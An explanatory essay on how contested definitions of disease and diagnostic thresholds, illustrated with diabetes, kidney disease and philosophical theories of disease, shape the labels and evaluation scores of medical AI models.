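# What counts as a disease or disability, and how the answer shapes labels in medical AI

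## How a diagnosis becomes a training label

Medical AI is software that reads scans, searches health records or estimates a patient's risk. Most of it learns from examples. Developers gather X-rays, blood results or records, attach an answer, called a label, to each one (such as "diabetes" or "no diabetes"), and adjust a model until its outputs match the labels. They then run the model on examples held back from training, compare its outputs with another set of answers, and publish a score.

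People supply those answers, and for many conditions they dispute them. A disease is a condition of the body or mind that medicine classes as pathological. People have long disagreed about the criteria, and *What Is a Disease for Doctors?* sorts their views into those based on biological dysfunction, social norms, or a mixture of the two. Illness is a person's own experience of being unwell, and a person can have a disease without feeling ill or feel ill without having a disease. Someone with raised blood sugar can feel fine for years, and someone in constant pain may have nothing that a test can find. In endometriosis, tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it, and Deslandes, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The problem with the 'truth'* that symptoms do not match the stage of the disease. A model trained to detect lesions would therefore identify different patients from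 one trained to detect pain.

### From the patient to the score

Suppose a 58-year-old woman's blood sugar has risen over several years. Her doctor usually decides whether to measure it, and doctors mostly order tests for people who have symptoms, earlier diagnoses or regular appointments. If she stays away from the clinic, her record will contain no blood sugar results, and a computer can easily misclassify her as healthy because they are missing.

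Suppose she does have a test, and her HbA1c, the share of her haemoglobin with sugar attached, is 49 mmol/mol. The World Health Organization's threshold for diabetes is 48. An expert body chose that cutoff on a continuous scale. Rules like this are a condition's diagnostic criteria. Haendel and Shwetar, in *Perspectives on the Current and Future State of Artificial Intelligence*, describe disease definitions as the standards doctors compare each patient against.

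Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) note in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, which uses blood samples from the research project UK Biobank, that a diagnosis takes confirmation and clinical judgement as well as a value past the threshold, and that a doctor may decide a borderline value does not need a diagnosis. Given a value of 49, one doctor might repeat the test, another might discuss diet, and a third might record a diagnosis of diabetes.

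Then someone has to enter the diagnosis as a code. The usual catalogue is the International Classification of Diseases, which grew from 180 diseases in 1900 to more than 120,000 codes, according to *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software*. After a hospital stay in the United States, a certified coder reads the chart and picks the codes, which determine what the hospital earns. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that these codes seldom show when the doctor made the diagnosis, and that some record a condition the doctors only considered.

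In Tasmania's emergency departments, any doctor, nurse or physiotherapist can enter a patient's diagnosis code, even if they never treated the patient, and the system does not log who entered it. In *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes* (Tran, Tham and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers checked the codes for 300 of these visits and gave the same rating to 208. Of those 208 codes, 66.8% were correct and 4.3% were clearly wrong. Most of the rest were too general or could not be judged because the notes had too little detail. These figures probably overstate the codes' accuracy because they leave out every visit on which the reviewers disagreed.

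Next, a research team wants to find everyone with diabetes in a million records. That is too many to read, so the team writes a computable definition, a rule that software can apply, such as the presence of a diabetes code, a prescription for a glucose-lowering drug, or an HbA1c past the threshold. These rules vary between teams. *PhenoFit* (Wiley, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) cites reviews that counted 66 computable definitions for asthma and 17 for heart attack, and notes that a rule as loose as "any abnormal" HbA1c leaves the next team to pick its own threshold. *Assessing the Impact of Computable Type 2 Diabetes Phenotypes* reports that there is no commonly agreed rule for type 2 diabetes. The usual procedure, described in *When algorithms infer gender*, ends with a check of the rule against more trustworthy labels, but only 5 of the 23 heart-failure rules that Wiley and colleagues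 examined came with any account of such a check.

The check matters because sensible-looking rules select the wrong people. *Computable phenotypes for research using real-world data* (Conte, Schlaeger and colleagues, 2026) describes an intensive-care trial that looked for new heart-rhythm problems by searching for newly ordered heart-rhythm drugs. The rule picked up patients who had received lidocaine to dull the sting of an anaesthetic, and others who were taking amiodarone tablets before surgery.

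Now the team has to say what the label is. Suppose that the 58-year-old's doctor judged the 49 to be borderline, recorded nothing, and entered a diabetes code three years later. Jeong and colleagues built four kinds of label from their data, and had she joined their study on the day of the test, they would have labelled her as follows:

- Under the recorded label (does she already have a diagnosis or treatment on file?), no.
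- Under the measured label (is her blood value past the threshold?), yes.
- Under the combined label (either of these), yes.
- Under the incident label (does a first record appear within a set period?), no for one year or two, yes for five.

Her blood is the same throughout. The target variable is the quantity that the developers train the model to predict, and here they have four to choose from. If they care about raised blood sugar but train on diagnosis codes, the code is a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of the one they care about.

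Training then pushes the model to reproduce its labels, including any consistent errors in them. Random errors tend to average out over thousands of examples. For that reason, one developer slightly overstates the problem in Högberg's *This ground truth is muddy anyway* (2025), a set of interviews with people who build medical AI, by saying that a machine trained on doctors' verdicts cannot be better than the doctor was. But if doctors in a region rarely test a certain group, the model learns that the group rarely has the disease. It will also score well against records with the same gap, a danger that *TRIAGE* raises about clinical evaluation in general.

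Whoever tests the model makes the last choice by picking a reference standard, the method whose results they will treat as correct. *Best Practices and Checklist for Reviewing Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Imaging Papers* allows either a widely accepted test or the reading of experienced doctors. Developers often call these results the "ground truth". Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, object that every ground truth depends on a series of human decisions and could have been different.

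*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows that a claim about whether AI helps people can depend on who graded the test images. In the study, 51 high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without advice from a deliberately imperfect classifier. When their answers were scored against the labels in the public dataset, the advice raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A radiologist and two trainees then regraded the X-rays and put 23 of the 50 in the uncertain middle grade. When the same answers were scored against the new grades for the other 27, the advice raised accuracy from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain too small to rule out chance. This does not show that the advice was useless, because part of the drop in significance comes from having fewer images, and the new grades may be no closer to the truth than the old labels.

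### What the scores measure

Most published scores come from a table like this one. The counts are invented.

| | Reference standard: condition present | Reference standard: condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the person | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Model does not flag the person | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a condition, and a model flags 80 of them along with 90 of the other 900. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 80%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the model does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Precision, which medical papers usually call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 80 of 170, or 47%. So a model with 90% specificity can still be wrong about more than half of the people it flags.

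Precision depends heavily on prevalence, the share of the population that has the condition. If only 20 people in 1,000 have the condition, a model with the sensitivity and specificity above flags 16 of them along with 98 people without it, and precision falls to 14%. The intensive-care trial had this problem. About 9% of the patients had a new rhythm problem, and the rule found 42% of those and correctly cleared 76% of the others. When it flagged someone, it was right about one time in six (the rounded figures give nearer one in seven), and the safety team rejected it.

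The Apple Watch can warn its wearer of possible high blood pressure, which it infers from optical pulse signals and does not measure directly, according to Apple's *Hypertension Notifications Validation Paper* (2025). Houston Methodist's *Smartwatch Hypertension Notifications* reports that the reference standard was 15 to 30 days of home monitoring. For readings of 130/80 or higher, the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* gives a sensitivity of 41.2% and a specificity of 92.3%. The probability that an alert is correct varies with the wearer; a modelling study described in the University of Utah's *Can smartwatches guard against hypertension* estimated that an alert raises the probability of hypertension from 36% to 75% among non-Hispanic Black adults, and from 24% to 63% among Hispanic adults.

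Many models produce a graded score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the model flags a person. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all cut-offs. It is the probability that the model scores a random case above a random non-case, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table above contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of a case and a non-case. If the model outputs only yes or no, it ranks the case higher in 80 × 810 = 64,800 pairs, or 72%, and ties in another 26%, so its AUROC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. AUROC alone does not determine where to put the cut-off or how many false alarms will follow.

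Kappa measures agreement between raters beyond what chance would produce. The same table can be read as the verdicts of two doctors, one in the rows and one in the columns. They agree on 890 people out of 1,000, but because both say "no" to most people, two doctors giving verdicts at random at the same rates would agree on about 764. Kappa divides the doctors' agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (890 − 764) / (1,000 − 764) = 0.53. On the scale that Tran and colleagues use, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and anything above 0.80 is almost perfect. Their own two reviewers reached 0.52. The three knee readers reached 0.18 on the five-grade arthritis scale before they conferred, although their grades usually fell within one step of each other.

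Sensitivity, specificity, precision and AUROC are all calculated as if the reference standard, in the columns of the table, were correct. If it is wrong about some people, all four shift, and working out by how much requires separate formulas. Kappa measures agreement between raters without assuming that either is right, so it cannot show which one is.

### Error, disagreement and disputed criteria

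Some labels are doubtful because the rater made a mistake. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* describes a set of heart tracings in which a person had two rhythm disorders but the label named only one. Other labels are doubtful because competent raters disagree under the same criteria. Doctors diagnose the cancer myeloma partly from the share of plasma cells in the bone marrow, but two blood specialists can disagree over whether a borderline cell is a plasma cell. Gitau (2026) argues in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that neither specialist is simply wrong. Labels can also be doubtful because the criteria themselves are in dispute. Wiley and colleagues cite heart-attack detection rules with a precision of 94.6% under criteria from the American Heart Association and 65.3% under those of the World Health Organization's MONICA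 project.

More careful annotation is the right way to fix mistakes. A second reader, a better-trained reader or a less tired one will spot a rhythm disorder that the first reader missed, and the first reader will accept the correction because both already agree on what counts as a rhythm disorder.

Extra care in labelling helps less when experts genuinely disagree. More raters give a better picture of how divided they are, and clearer instructions may bring some of them together, but a borderline cell remains borderline. Experts who labelled lung-ultrasound clips for *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* were unanimous on only 52.5% of the test cases. A majority vote turns such a split into one firm answer, and Gitau objects that this removes any sign that the case was in doubt. Discussion doesn't guarantee a consistent answer either. When the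 knee readers met to settle their differences, X-rays that had received identical sets of grades could end up with different verdicts.

Annotators cannot settle a dispute over diagnostic criteria, however carefully they work. Ten flawless annotators labeling the heart-attack records would still need someone to tell them which of the two sets of criteria to apply. They would agree perfectly under either set, with a kappa of 1, but the two sets would produce different labels. High agreement therefore shows that annotators are applying a rule consistently, not that the rule is a good one. Choosing between rules requires evidence about what happens to the patients each one includes or leaves out, and a view about what the diagnosis is for.

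Endometriosis is in this position now. Seeing the lesions during surgery was long the accepted standard for diagnosis, but as imaging improved, recent European and Australasian guidelines stopped naming surgery as the gold standard. Deslandes and colleagues point out that scans often miss superficial disease, while surgery is mostly done on patients whom doctors already strongly suspect of having endometriosis. Rereading every scan and surgical report would not tell a developer which of them should supply the label.

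A single dataset of sleep recordings can have all three problems. A scorer can slip, scorers often disagree about when one sleep stage ends and the next begins, and the definitions of the stages can change when the standard does. These problems look the same in the finished file, which contains only a label with no explanation. Telling them apart requires going back to the raters, who will withdraw a label they recognize as a slip but defend one they meant.

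## Theories of what makes a condition a disease

Experts who defend opposite labels for the same patient may disagree about what a disease is. Philosophers of medicine have argued over that question for half a century, mostly about whether biology alone can answer it. Naturalists think it can, because they define a disease as a failure of some part of the body or mind to perform its function, whatever anyone feels about it. Normativists think that calling a condition a disease partly means judging it to be bad. Both sides count injuries, birth defects and mental disorders as diseases, along with infections and cancers.

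People have disagreed about whether the bone loss that comes with age, grief after a death, and homosexuality are diseases, which makes them good tests of these theories. The American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its diagnostic manual in 1973.

### Disease as subnormal function

Most of the debate starts from the American philosopher Christopher Boorse. Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, takes the old medical axiom that health is the absence of disease and tries to define disease without mentioning anybody's wishes. The definition, which he later named the biostatistical theory, has four premises:

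1. The *reference class*, the group with which to compare a person, is a natural class of organisms with a uniform functional design. For humans this means people of the same age group and sex.
2. The *normal function* of a part or process is what it typically contributes, in that class, to an individual's survival and reproduction.
3. A person is *healthy* if every internal part is ready to perform all its normal functions, on the occasions that typically call for them, with at least typical efficiency.
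4. A *disease* is a type of internal state that reduces one or more of these abilities below typical efficiency.

A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping typically helps to keep the organism alive, so only the pumping is the heart's function. Comparing people with others their age explains why a baby who cannot walk is healthy and an adult who cannot walk is not. Human blood usually clots and human arms never grow back, so comparing people with what is typical of humans explains why haemophilia is a disease and the inability to regrow a lost arm is not.

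A condition can meet this definition even if nobody dislikes it. In an earlier paper, *On the Distinction between Disease and Illness* (1975), Boorse reserves value judgements for the term "illness". He calls a disease an illness only if it is incapacitating enough to be undesirable for the person, to entitle them to special treatment and to excuse behaviour that others would normally criticise. This is narrower than the everyday sense of feeling unwell. Athlete's foot, for example, is a disease but not an illness. So for Boorse, calling a condition a disease does not imply that it should be treated.

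Boorse admits that his definition of disease as below-typical function fits medical usage badly in places. It would exclude conditions that everybody has, so he added a clause to cover limitations caused by environmental agents, such as lung irritation from polluted air. The definition also excludes declines in function that arise from within the body and are typical for a person's age, although some medical texts list them as diseases. Boorse left this anomaly unsolved.

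### Choosing the comparison group

Boorse's definition of disease depends on which reference classes he allows. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, considers what would follow if heavy drinkers had their own. Liver damage is common among them, so a heavy drinker with a damaged liver would function normally for the class and count as healthy. To avoid this, Boorse has to exclude heavy drinkers as a class while keeping classes based on age and sex. He cannot justify the exclusion by saying that heavy drinkers have diseased livers, because that relies on the concept of disease he is trying to define.

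Kingma examines the words "natural", "uniform" and "design" in Boorse's first premise for a factual test of which groups qualify. Diseases occur in nature, as sexes do. If "natural" means common, short-sighted people qualify and queen bees do not. People with Down's syndrome share uniform, recognisable features, and their condition is genetic, just as a man's sex is. Evolution doesn't obviously help either, since natural selection also maintains sickle-cell anaemia, and Boorse denies that evolution bears on health.

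She then imagines a rival theory that differs from Boorse's only in also defining reference classes by sexual orientation. Under Boorse's theory, a gay man has a disease because his sexual desires contribute less to reproduction than is typical of men his age. Under the rival theory, he is healthy because he is typical of gay men. The biological facts are the same under both theories, so they can't determine which one to use.

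Kingma expects Boorse to reply that his reference classes are simply the ones that bear on health, and that a builder who picks wood over concrete makes a value judgement without making "wood" an evaluative concept. She accepts this but thinks it leaves him with a smaller claim than his original one. Once the reference classes are chosen, the rest is factual, but the choice can reflect a view about, for example, normal sexual attraction.

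Some naturalists have looked for a factual way to choose reference groups. Wiśniewski (2012) proposed a test in *A note on being healthy*, and Kingma objects in her reply that anyone can get around it by redescribing the group. As she reads it, the test excludes a group if the feature its members share is what shortens their lives. It therefore excludes people with diabetes but admits people with glucose in their urine, who are largely the same people, because the glucose is only a sign of the diabetes that harms them.

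*A naturalist response to Kingma's critique of naturalist accounts of disease* argues that even if people can apply a definition of dysfunction without value judgements, values may still influence the choice of that definition over its competitors. A naturalist can answer that scientists often choose between theories by seeing which fits the clear cases best, and that this needs no moral commitments. This answer works for the heavy drinkers, because nobody thinks their livers are healthy. It works less well for homosexuality, because people disagreed about whether it was a disease.

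### Disease as a bad thing to have

Normativists include a value judgement in the definition of disease. *Wherein is the concept of disease normative?* (Amoretti and Lalumera, 2021) compares several versions. Lennart Nordenfelt defines health as the ability to achieve one's "vital goals", those necessary for minimal happiness, and diseases as types of internal condition that usually undermine that ability. Bill Fulford starts from the experience of being unable to do something that one would ordinarily just do, such as lift an arm. Rachel Cooper's version, the easiest to apply, defines a disease as a condition that is bad to have, that the person is unlucky to have, and that doctors could potentially treat.

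Boorse had already collected counterexamples to simpler accounts of disease. Being short can harm a person's life more than a minor allergy does, and needing sleep is a nuisance, but shortness and the need for sleep aren't diseases. Flat feet and cowpox are diseases, even though flat feet could spare a man army service and cowpox could save someone in a smallpox epidemic. Medical treatment doesn't determine what counts as a disease, because doctors prescribe contraceptives to healthy people and cannot treat some acknowledged diseases. Biologists also study the diseases of sharks and fruit flies without assuming that these animals' health is desirable.

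Cooper's extra conditions deal with some of this. She counts people as unlucky if they are worse off than they could reasonably have expected. Nobody can reasonably expect to do without sleep, so needing it is not a disease. Unwanted pregnancy is harder for her to exclude, because it can be bad, unlucky and treatable, yet hardly anyone would call it a disease. According to Schwartz's *Defining Dysfunction* (2007), the philosophers Charles Culver and Bernard Gert faced the same problem with their definition of a "malady" and eventually accepted that pregnancy is one.

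Cooper also judges harm person by person, so the same bodily state can be a disease in one patient and not in another. Two people with identical scans might then need different labels, and a model given only the scans could not learn the difference. Cooper need not see this as a fault in the theory, since she thinks that diseases form no natural class and that people group them together because of their effects on human lives.

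### Harmful dysfunction

Jerome Wakefield, who developed his theory with mental disorders in mind, defines disease using both biology and values. As *What We Argue about when We Argue about Disease* (Fagerberg, 2023) explains, he counts a condition as a disease if and only if it meets two criteria. It must harm the person, or deprive them of a benefit, by the standards of their culture. It must also result from an internal mechanism's inability to perform its natural function, meaning an effect that helps to explain, in evolutionary terms, why the mechanism exists.

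Requiring both harm and a failed internal mechanism excludes cases that either requirement alone would let in. Bankruptcy harms people without any mechanism inside them failing. A few sperm that cannot swim are failed mechanisms, but they do not harm a fertile man.

Boorse defines a part's function by what it typically contributes in the present population, while Wakefield defines it by what natural selection favoured. Cosmides and Tooby (1999), in *Toward an Evolutionary Taxonomy of Treatable Conditions*, support Wakefield. They argue that selection built each mechanism to solve a particular problem under ancestral conditions, which gives a standard for judging whether the mechanism is impaired. By that standard, a taste for sugar that helped foragers survive is not a dysfunction in a city full of sweets, even if it causes serious harm there.

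Both parts of the theory can be hard to apply. What counts as harm varies with culture, so the same person might have a disorder in one country and not in another. The evolutionary part requires knowing how a mechanism evolved, and for many mental mechanisms nobody knows that history in detail.

### How much loss is too much

Boorse's and Wakefield's theories both need a boundary between poor function and failed function. Schwartz, a philosopher of medicine at Indiana University, calls the task of finding it the line-drawing problem. He gives the example of Mr Smith, a 70-year-old man with heart disease. Ejection fraction measures how much blood the heart pushes out with each beat, and the average is 60%. After a heart attack, Mr Smith's was about 50%, which is low but normal. It then fell to 20%, and he went into hospital with heart failure. Everyone agrees that 20% is abnormal. The problem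 is to explain why 50% is normal and where between 50% and 20% normal function ends.

Wakefield answers that natural selection favoured a range of performance and that dysfunction lies outside it. Schwartz objects that Mr Smith acquired his heart failure during his life, so selection neither favoured nor removed it. He adds that selection only ranks variants against one another. Suppose carriers of five inherited variants have an expected 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 offspring. Selection favours the second variant over the first and the fifth over all the others, but this ranking does not show where function fails. Wakefield allows that convention partly sets such boundaries.

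Boorse defines disease statistically, as performance that falls a certain distance below the average for the reference class. He says that people can only choose this distance by convention, and Schwartz takes him to mean somewhere near two standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, about 23 people in every 1,000 fall below that line. This proportion is the same however healthy or sick the population is, because the line moves with the average.

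Classing only the bottom 2% or so as diseased produces errors in both directions. If a group of 20-year-old men all had ejection fractions between 50% and 70%, the lowest 2% would count as having heart disease despite having no ill effects. Among older people, the rule would miss many who are ill. Schwartz cites serious urinary problems from an enlarged prostate in more than 17% of men over 70, and dementia of the Alzheimer's type in 16% of people over 85. Most of them would be classed as normal.

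Schwartz proposes that how poorly a part of the body must work to count as dysfunctional should depend partly on the consequences. He imagines two brain areas that both lose cells with age. In one, the worst-functioning 30% of 70-year-old men have symptoms of Parkinson's disease; in the other, only the worst 2% do. He thinks doctors would call the first area dysfunctional in 30% of these men and the second in 2%, and that seems right. A bad consequence counts only if it significantly reduces some activity that has long been standard in the species, such as seeing, speaking or running, so a man who merely wishes his ejection fraction were higher does not have heart disease.

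This is a better rule than a fixed percentage, but Schwartz admits that it supplies no formula, so somebody still has to decide how bad a consequence must be. The rule also has trouble with silent damage, such as a patch of diseased liver cells that has no effect on the liver as a whole. *A domino theory of disease* considers a similar problem, whether a single dead cell in an otherwise healthy body is a disease, and argues that a dysfunction is a disease only if it makes other parts fail too.

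Boorse does not think this threatens his theory. He writes that the exact line is "usually academic", because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. That is true of Mr Smith at 20%, but it does not help with the 58-year-old woman whose HbA1c was one unit past the diabetes threshold, and many medical labels involve borderline cases like hers. Boorse answers the suggestion that values influence where doctors put the line by arguing that one can keep disease value-free and say that doctors sometimes treat normal conditions for good reasons.

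Amoretti and Lalumera propose a less strict naturalism, which they call value-conscious naturalism. On this view, values may help to set the threshold for disease without being part of what "disease" means, and many other scientific concepts depend on people's interests in the same way. This seems the most defensible form of naturalism. But anyone who builds a dataset still needs a threshold, and biology does not supply one.

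### What the argument is about

Philosophers have proposed more and more definitions of disease without agreeing on one. Veit (2021), in *Experimental philosophy of medicine and the concepts of health and disease*, explains why with an argument from the philosopher Maël Lemoine. Philosophers test a definition against clear cases, such as whether it includes asthma and excludes pregnancy. But several definitions can pass every clear test and still classify disputed conditions differently, and the method then gives no way to choose between them.

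Fagerberg thinks the participants in this debate have misdescribed what they are doing. They say they are analysing what people mean by a word, but then they should care which word it is and who uses it. Nordenfelt analyses "malady", Cooper switched from "disease" to "disorder", and Boorse switched from "disease" to "pathological condition", yet all three assume they are discussing the same thing. Fagerberg notes that a Google Scholar search for "medical disorder", a term Wakefield uses, soon leads to him. She suggests that the arguments make sense if pathology is a real kind, like gold. Atomic number determines whether something is gold, and a whole community can be wrong about which objects have the right one.

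That would explain why the philosophers feel free to correct ordinary usage, but it does not show that such a kind exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* describes another possibility, that diseases are like weeds. Each species of weed is a real plant that botanists can study, but the species form a group only because people don't want them.

If the question is about how people use the word "disease", the obvious method is to ask them, but few researchers have. Van der Linden and Schermer (2024) summarise the existing studies. In one, Bjørn Hofmann asked physicians to sort a list of conditions into diseases and non-diseases, and they disagreed. In another, Karien Stronks and colleagues asked people in the street what health meant to them, and the answers varied with social class.

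Van der Linden and Schermer interviewed 17 Dutch doctors, policy makers, patient representatives and other professionals, and analysed 16 of the interviews. Some said a general definition would be convenient, but none thought one could be both exhaustive and useful. The definition people needed depended on their work. A broad, vague definition of health can help a politician argue for prevention, while a clinician needs a threshold. Some worried that using several definitions at once would make it harder for institutions, or doctors and patients, to understand one another. The researchers picked people who had spoken publicly about problems with defining health and disease or worked where such problems were likely, so the interviews show what kinds of problems arise, but not how common they are.

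Surveys can show that doctors disagree about what counts as a disease, but not who is right. This has led some authors to drop or replace the question. Germund Hesslow argued in 1993, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that most clinical decisions don't require the concept of disease. A doctor considering a drug for thin bones needs to know the patient's risk of a fracture and how much the drug would reduce it. A developer could likewise train a model to predict fractures. This approach is harder for an insurer deciding which claims to pay or a health ministry that wants to count cases.

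Schroeder, in *Rethinking Health*, suggests asking first what makes one person healthier than another, and compares health to tallness. To be tall is just to be taller than enough other things, so "taller than" is the more basic idea. If health works the same way, researchers could rank people as more or less healthy before anyone decides who counts as healthy.

Schwartz (2007), in *Decision and discovery in defining 'disease'*, describes a stalemate in which naturalists and normativists can each find serious faults in the other's theory. Schwartz (2017) recommends treating any definition of disease as a proposal for how to use the word in the future. Because a proposal can suit one use and not another, this approach leads easily to pluralism, the view that medicine needs several concepts of disease. Some of the Dutch interviewees were comfortable with that view.

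Schermer and Binney, in *A Pragmatic Approach to Conceptualization of Health and Disease*, want to judge concepts by what they do in practice. They complain that the old debate concentrates on the general line between normal and pathological and gives little guidance on defining particular diseases. Lalumera (2025), in *Health Concepts in Medicine and the Role of Philosophy*, adds a step she calls conceptual choice. Besides asking whether a concept serves its purpose, one must ask whether the purpose matters more than competing ones and whether the people promoting it are entitled to do so. She points out that counterexamples are not enough to refute a definition chosen this way, and that a critic has to give reasons against adopting it. For example, when astronomers changed the definition of a planet and so excluded Pluto, people who still called Pluto a planet did not refute them.

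This approach could hand the decision to whoever has the most influence. Lalumera's questions about entitlement are meant to prevent that, but they leave open who should answer them. Still, this is the only approach here that requires people to state what a label is for before they argue about who should get it, and dataset builders can do that even while philosophers disagree.

### Bone loss, grief and homosexuality

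The table shows how each of the three main theories would label the test conditions. Several of these labels come from applying a theory's definition to a condition that the original work does not discuss.

| Theory | Bone loss typical for an 80-year-old | Ordinary grief after a death | Homosexuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boorse | Not a disease | Not a disease, if grieving is a normal function | A disease, but not necessarily an illness |
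| Cooper | Usually not a disease | Sometimes a disease | Not a disease, unless it is bad for that person |
| Wakefield | Unsettled | Not a disorder | Depends on the culture and on a disputed function |

Suppose an 80-year-old woman's bones are about as dense as those of most women her age. Under Boorse's theory, which compares her with those women, she has no disease, though he could say that thin bones make a future injury more likely. Her doctors would probably diagnose osteoporosis, because the World Health Organization's threshold is a bone density 2.5 standard deviations below the average for young adults, and a woman can be past that threshold and still be typical for 80. Whether a dataset labels her as a case therefore depends on whether someone compares her with women of 80 or women of 30.

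Under Cooper's theory, she is unlucky only if she could reasonably have expected stronger bones, and at 80 she probably could not. It is unclear whether her weak bones are a disease under Wakefield's theory. A broken hip is a harm, but it is hard to say whether natural selection ever favoured bones that stay dense at 80. Schwartz reports evolutionary theories on which ageing has no function and is a side effect of processes that help the young to reproduce. Under his own rule, her bones would be dysfunctional if their weakness seriously reduced her ability to stand or walk, even if many other people had equally weak bones.

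Under Boorse's theory, whether grief is a disease depends on whether grieving is a normal function of the mind. If it is, a widow who cannot sleep or concentrate after her husband's death is functioning normally. Otherwise, her lost sleep is a drop in function like any other. Wakefield can say that her grief is painful but involves no dysfunction, provided that grief is an evolved response to loss.

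Cooper's test gives odder results for grief. Grief is bad to have, and doctors can offer therapy or drugs. A parent who loses a child could reasonably have expected better, while someone whose mother dies at 97 perhaps could not, so only the grieving parent would have a disease. Cooper could reply that the bad luck is the death, which no doctor can treat. Nordenfelt allows a middle verdict, since on his view a person can be ill, meaning unable to pursue their vital goals, without a malady causing it.

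Persistent grief again raises the problem of where to draw the line between health and disease. The World Health Organization's classification allows a diagnosis of prolonged grief disorder from six months after the death, while the American Psychiatric Association's manual requires twelve months for adults. A woman widowed eight months ago could therefore have the disorder under the first set of criteria but not the second.

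Boorse wrote in 1975 that homosexuality might be a disease without being an illness. He argued that one normal function of sexual desire is to promote reproduction, but that the only good reason to want typical desires would be that they made one happier, which needed evidence. Kingma notes that Boorse continued to defend the disease label while denying that homosexuality is bad or needs treatment. The distinction is consistent, but a label in a database does not include Boorse's explanation, and a reader who sees "disease" will probably take it as a reason to treat.

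Under Cooper's theory, homosexuality is not a disease in someone who is content with it. It might be one in someone who suffers from it, so Cooper needs a way to separate harm caused by the orientation from harm caused by hostile people. The American psychiatric manual took a similar position for more than a decade after 1973, keeping a diagnosis for people distressed by their own orientation. Under Wakefield's theory, the answer depends partly on what a culture counts as harm. If some mechanism has failed in a gay man, he could have a disorder in one country but not in a more tolerant one.

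People who agree that psychiatry was right to stop classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder still disagree about why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both views. Constructivists, who think that human interests rather than biological facts decide what is a disease, point out that activists won on moral grounds, without any new discovery. Naturalists reply that the activists made psychiatrists see that they had broken their own scientific rules. Lalumera describes the episode as a change in the definition of mental disorder, which excluded homosexuality much as the new definition of a planet excluded Pluto.

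Hesslow would ask what help, if any, a particular gay patient wanted, and would not need to decide whether homosexuality is a disease. If Fagerberg is right that pathology is a real kind, that question had a correct answer that no vote or survey could have changed. A pluralist might allow a biologist studying reproduction to use a category that no psychiatrist should use as a diagnosis. Lalumera would first ask what the diagnosis was for. If it was for helping patients, one can ask whether it did, but if it was for enforcing a sexual norm, its success would be no reason to keep it. Whichever theory is right, psychiatric records from before 1973 contain a diagnosis that the diagnostic manual then withdrew, and a model trained on them would learn to assign it.

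## Diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia as measured and as recorded

Diabetes, chronic kidney disease and anaemia can be difficult to label, even though each has a published threshold that a blood test can check. Specialists still argue over some of the thresholds, and doctors often record no diagnosis for a patient whose result is past one.

### How experts chose the numbers

In 2009 an international expert committee proposed an HbA1c of 6.5% (48 mmol/mol) as the threshold for diagnosing diabetes, after looking at how the risk of moderate retinopathy, an eye disease that diabetes causes, rises with HbA1c. The committee put specificity ahead of sensitivity, accepting that the test would miss some people with diabetes in order to keep false diagnoses few. WHO's *Use of Glycated Haemoglobin (HbA1c) in the Diagnosis of Diabetes Mellitus* (2011) recommends the same threshold and warns that a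 lower value does not exclude diabetes.

The older tests measure glucose itself, after a fast or a sugary drink. In *Diagnosis of diabetes*, Stratton, Gough and colleagues compared the two approaches in Australia and Britain. Among the British participants, 49% had diabetes by the glucose criteria and 46% by HbA1c, but a single HbA1c test would have missed 49% of the people the glucose tests identified. Two datasets based on different tests could therefore have nearly the same prevalence of diabetes but very different patients labelled as diabetic.

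Kidney disease is harder, because laboratories rarely measure the quantity that defines it. This quantity, the glomerular filtration rate, is the millilitres of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, scaled to a standard body size. Measuring it directly requires a tracer substance, so laboratories estimate it from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. Under international guidelines, a patient has chronic kidney disease when the estimate stays below 60 for at least three months, or when the urine persistently contains too much of the protein albumin. According to *Cystatin C and creatinine-based eGFR levels and their correlation to long-term morbidity*, experts originally chose 60 from clinical experience and theory, and large studies later found that kidney failure, heart disease and death were more common below it.

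Kidney filtration falls from about age 40, even in people who seem healthy. In 2019 a group of specialists proposed a threshold that also falls with age: 75 for people under 40, 60 for those aged 40 to 64, and 45 from 65. Lees and Shlipak oppose the change in *Age‐adapted eGFR thresholds underestimate the risks beyond kidney failure associated with CKD* (2022). Delanaye, Vart and colleagues present both sides in *Age-adapted versus age-independent eGFR thresholds to diagnose CKD* (2025). Delanaye compares older patients with healthy people of the same age, much as Boorse would, and concludes that the fixed threshold turns ordinary ageing into a disease. Vart replies that the "healthy" older people in such comparisons may have undiagnosed disease, and that an older patient at higher risk gains nothing from hearing that the risk is normal.

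Delanaye and Vart cite the same Canadian study for opposite conclusions. It followed people aged 65 or over with filtration between 45 and 59 and normal urine albumin, and compared them with people of similar age whose filtration was 60 to 89. Over five years, at most 0.12% of the first group had kidney failure. Delanaye calls their risk of death similar to the comparison group's, while Vart points out that it was 36% higher (8.3% against 6.1%). They disagree about whether an extra 2.2 deaths per 100 people is enough to call the lower filtration a disease, and a larger study would not settle that.

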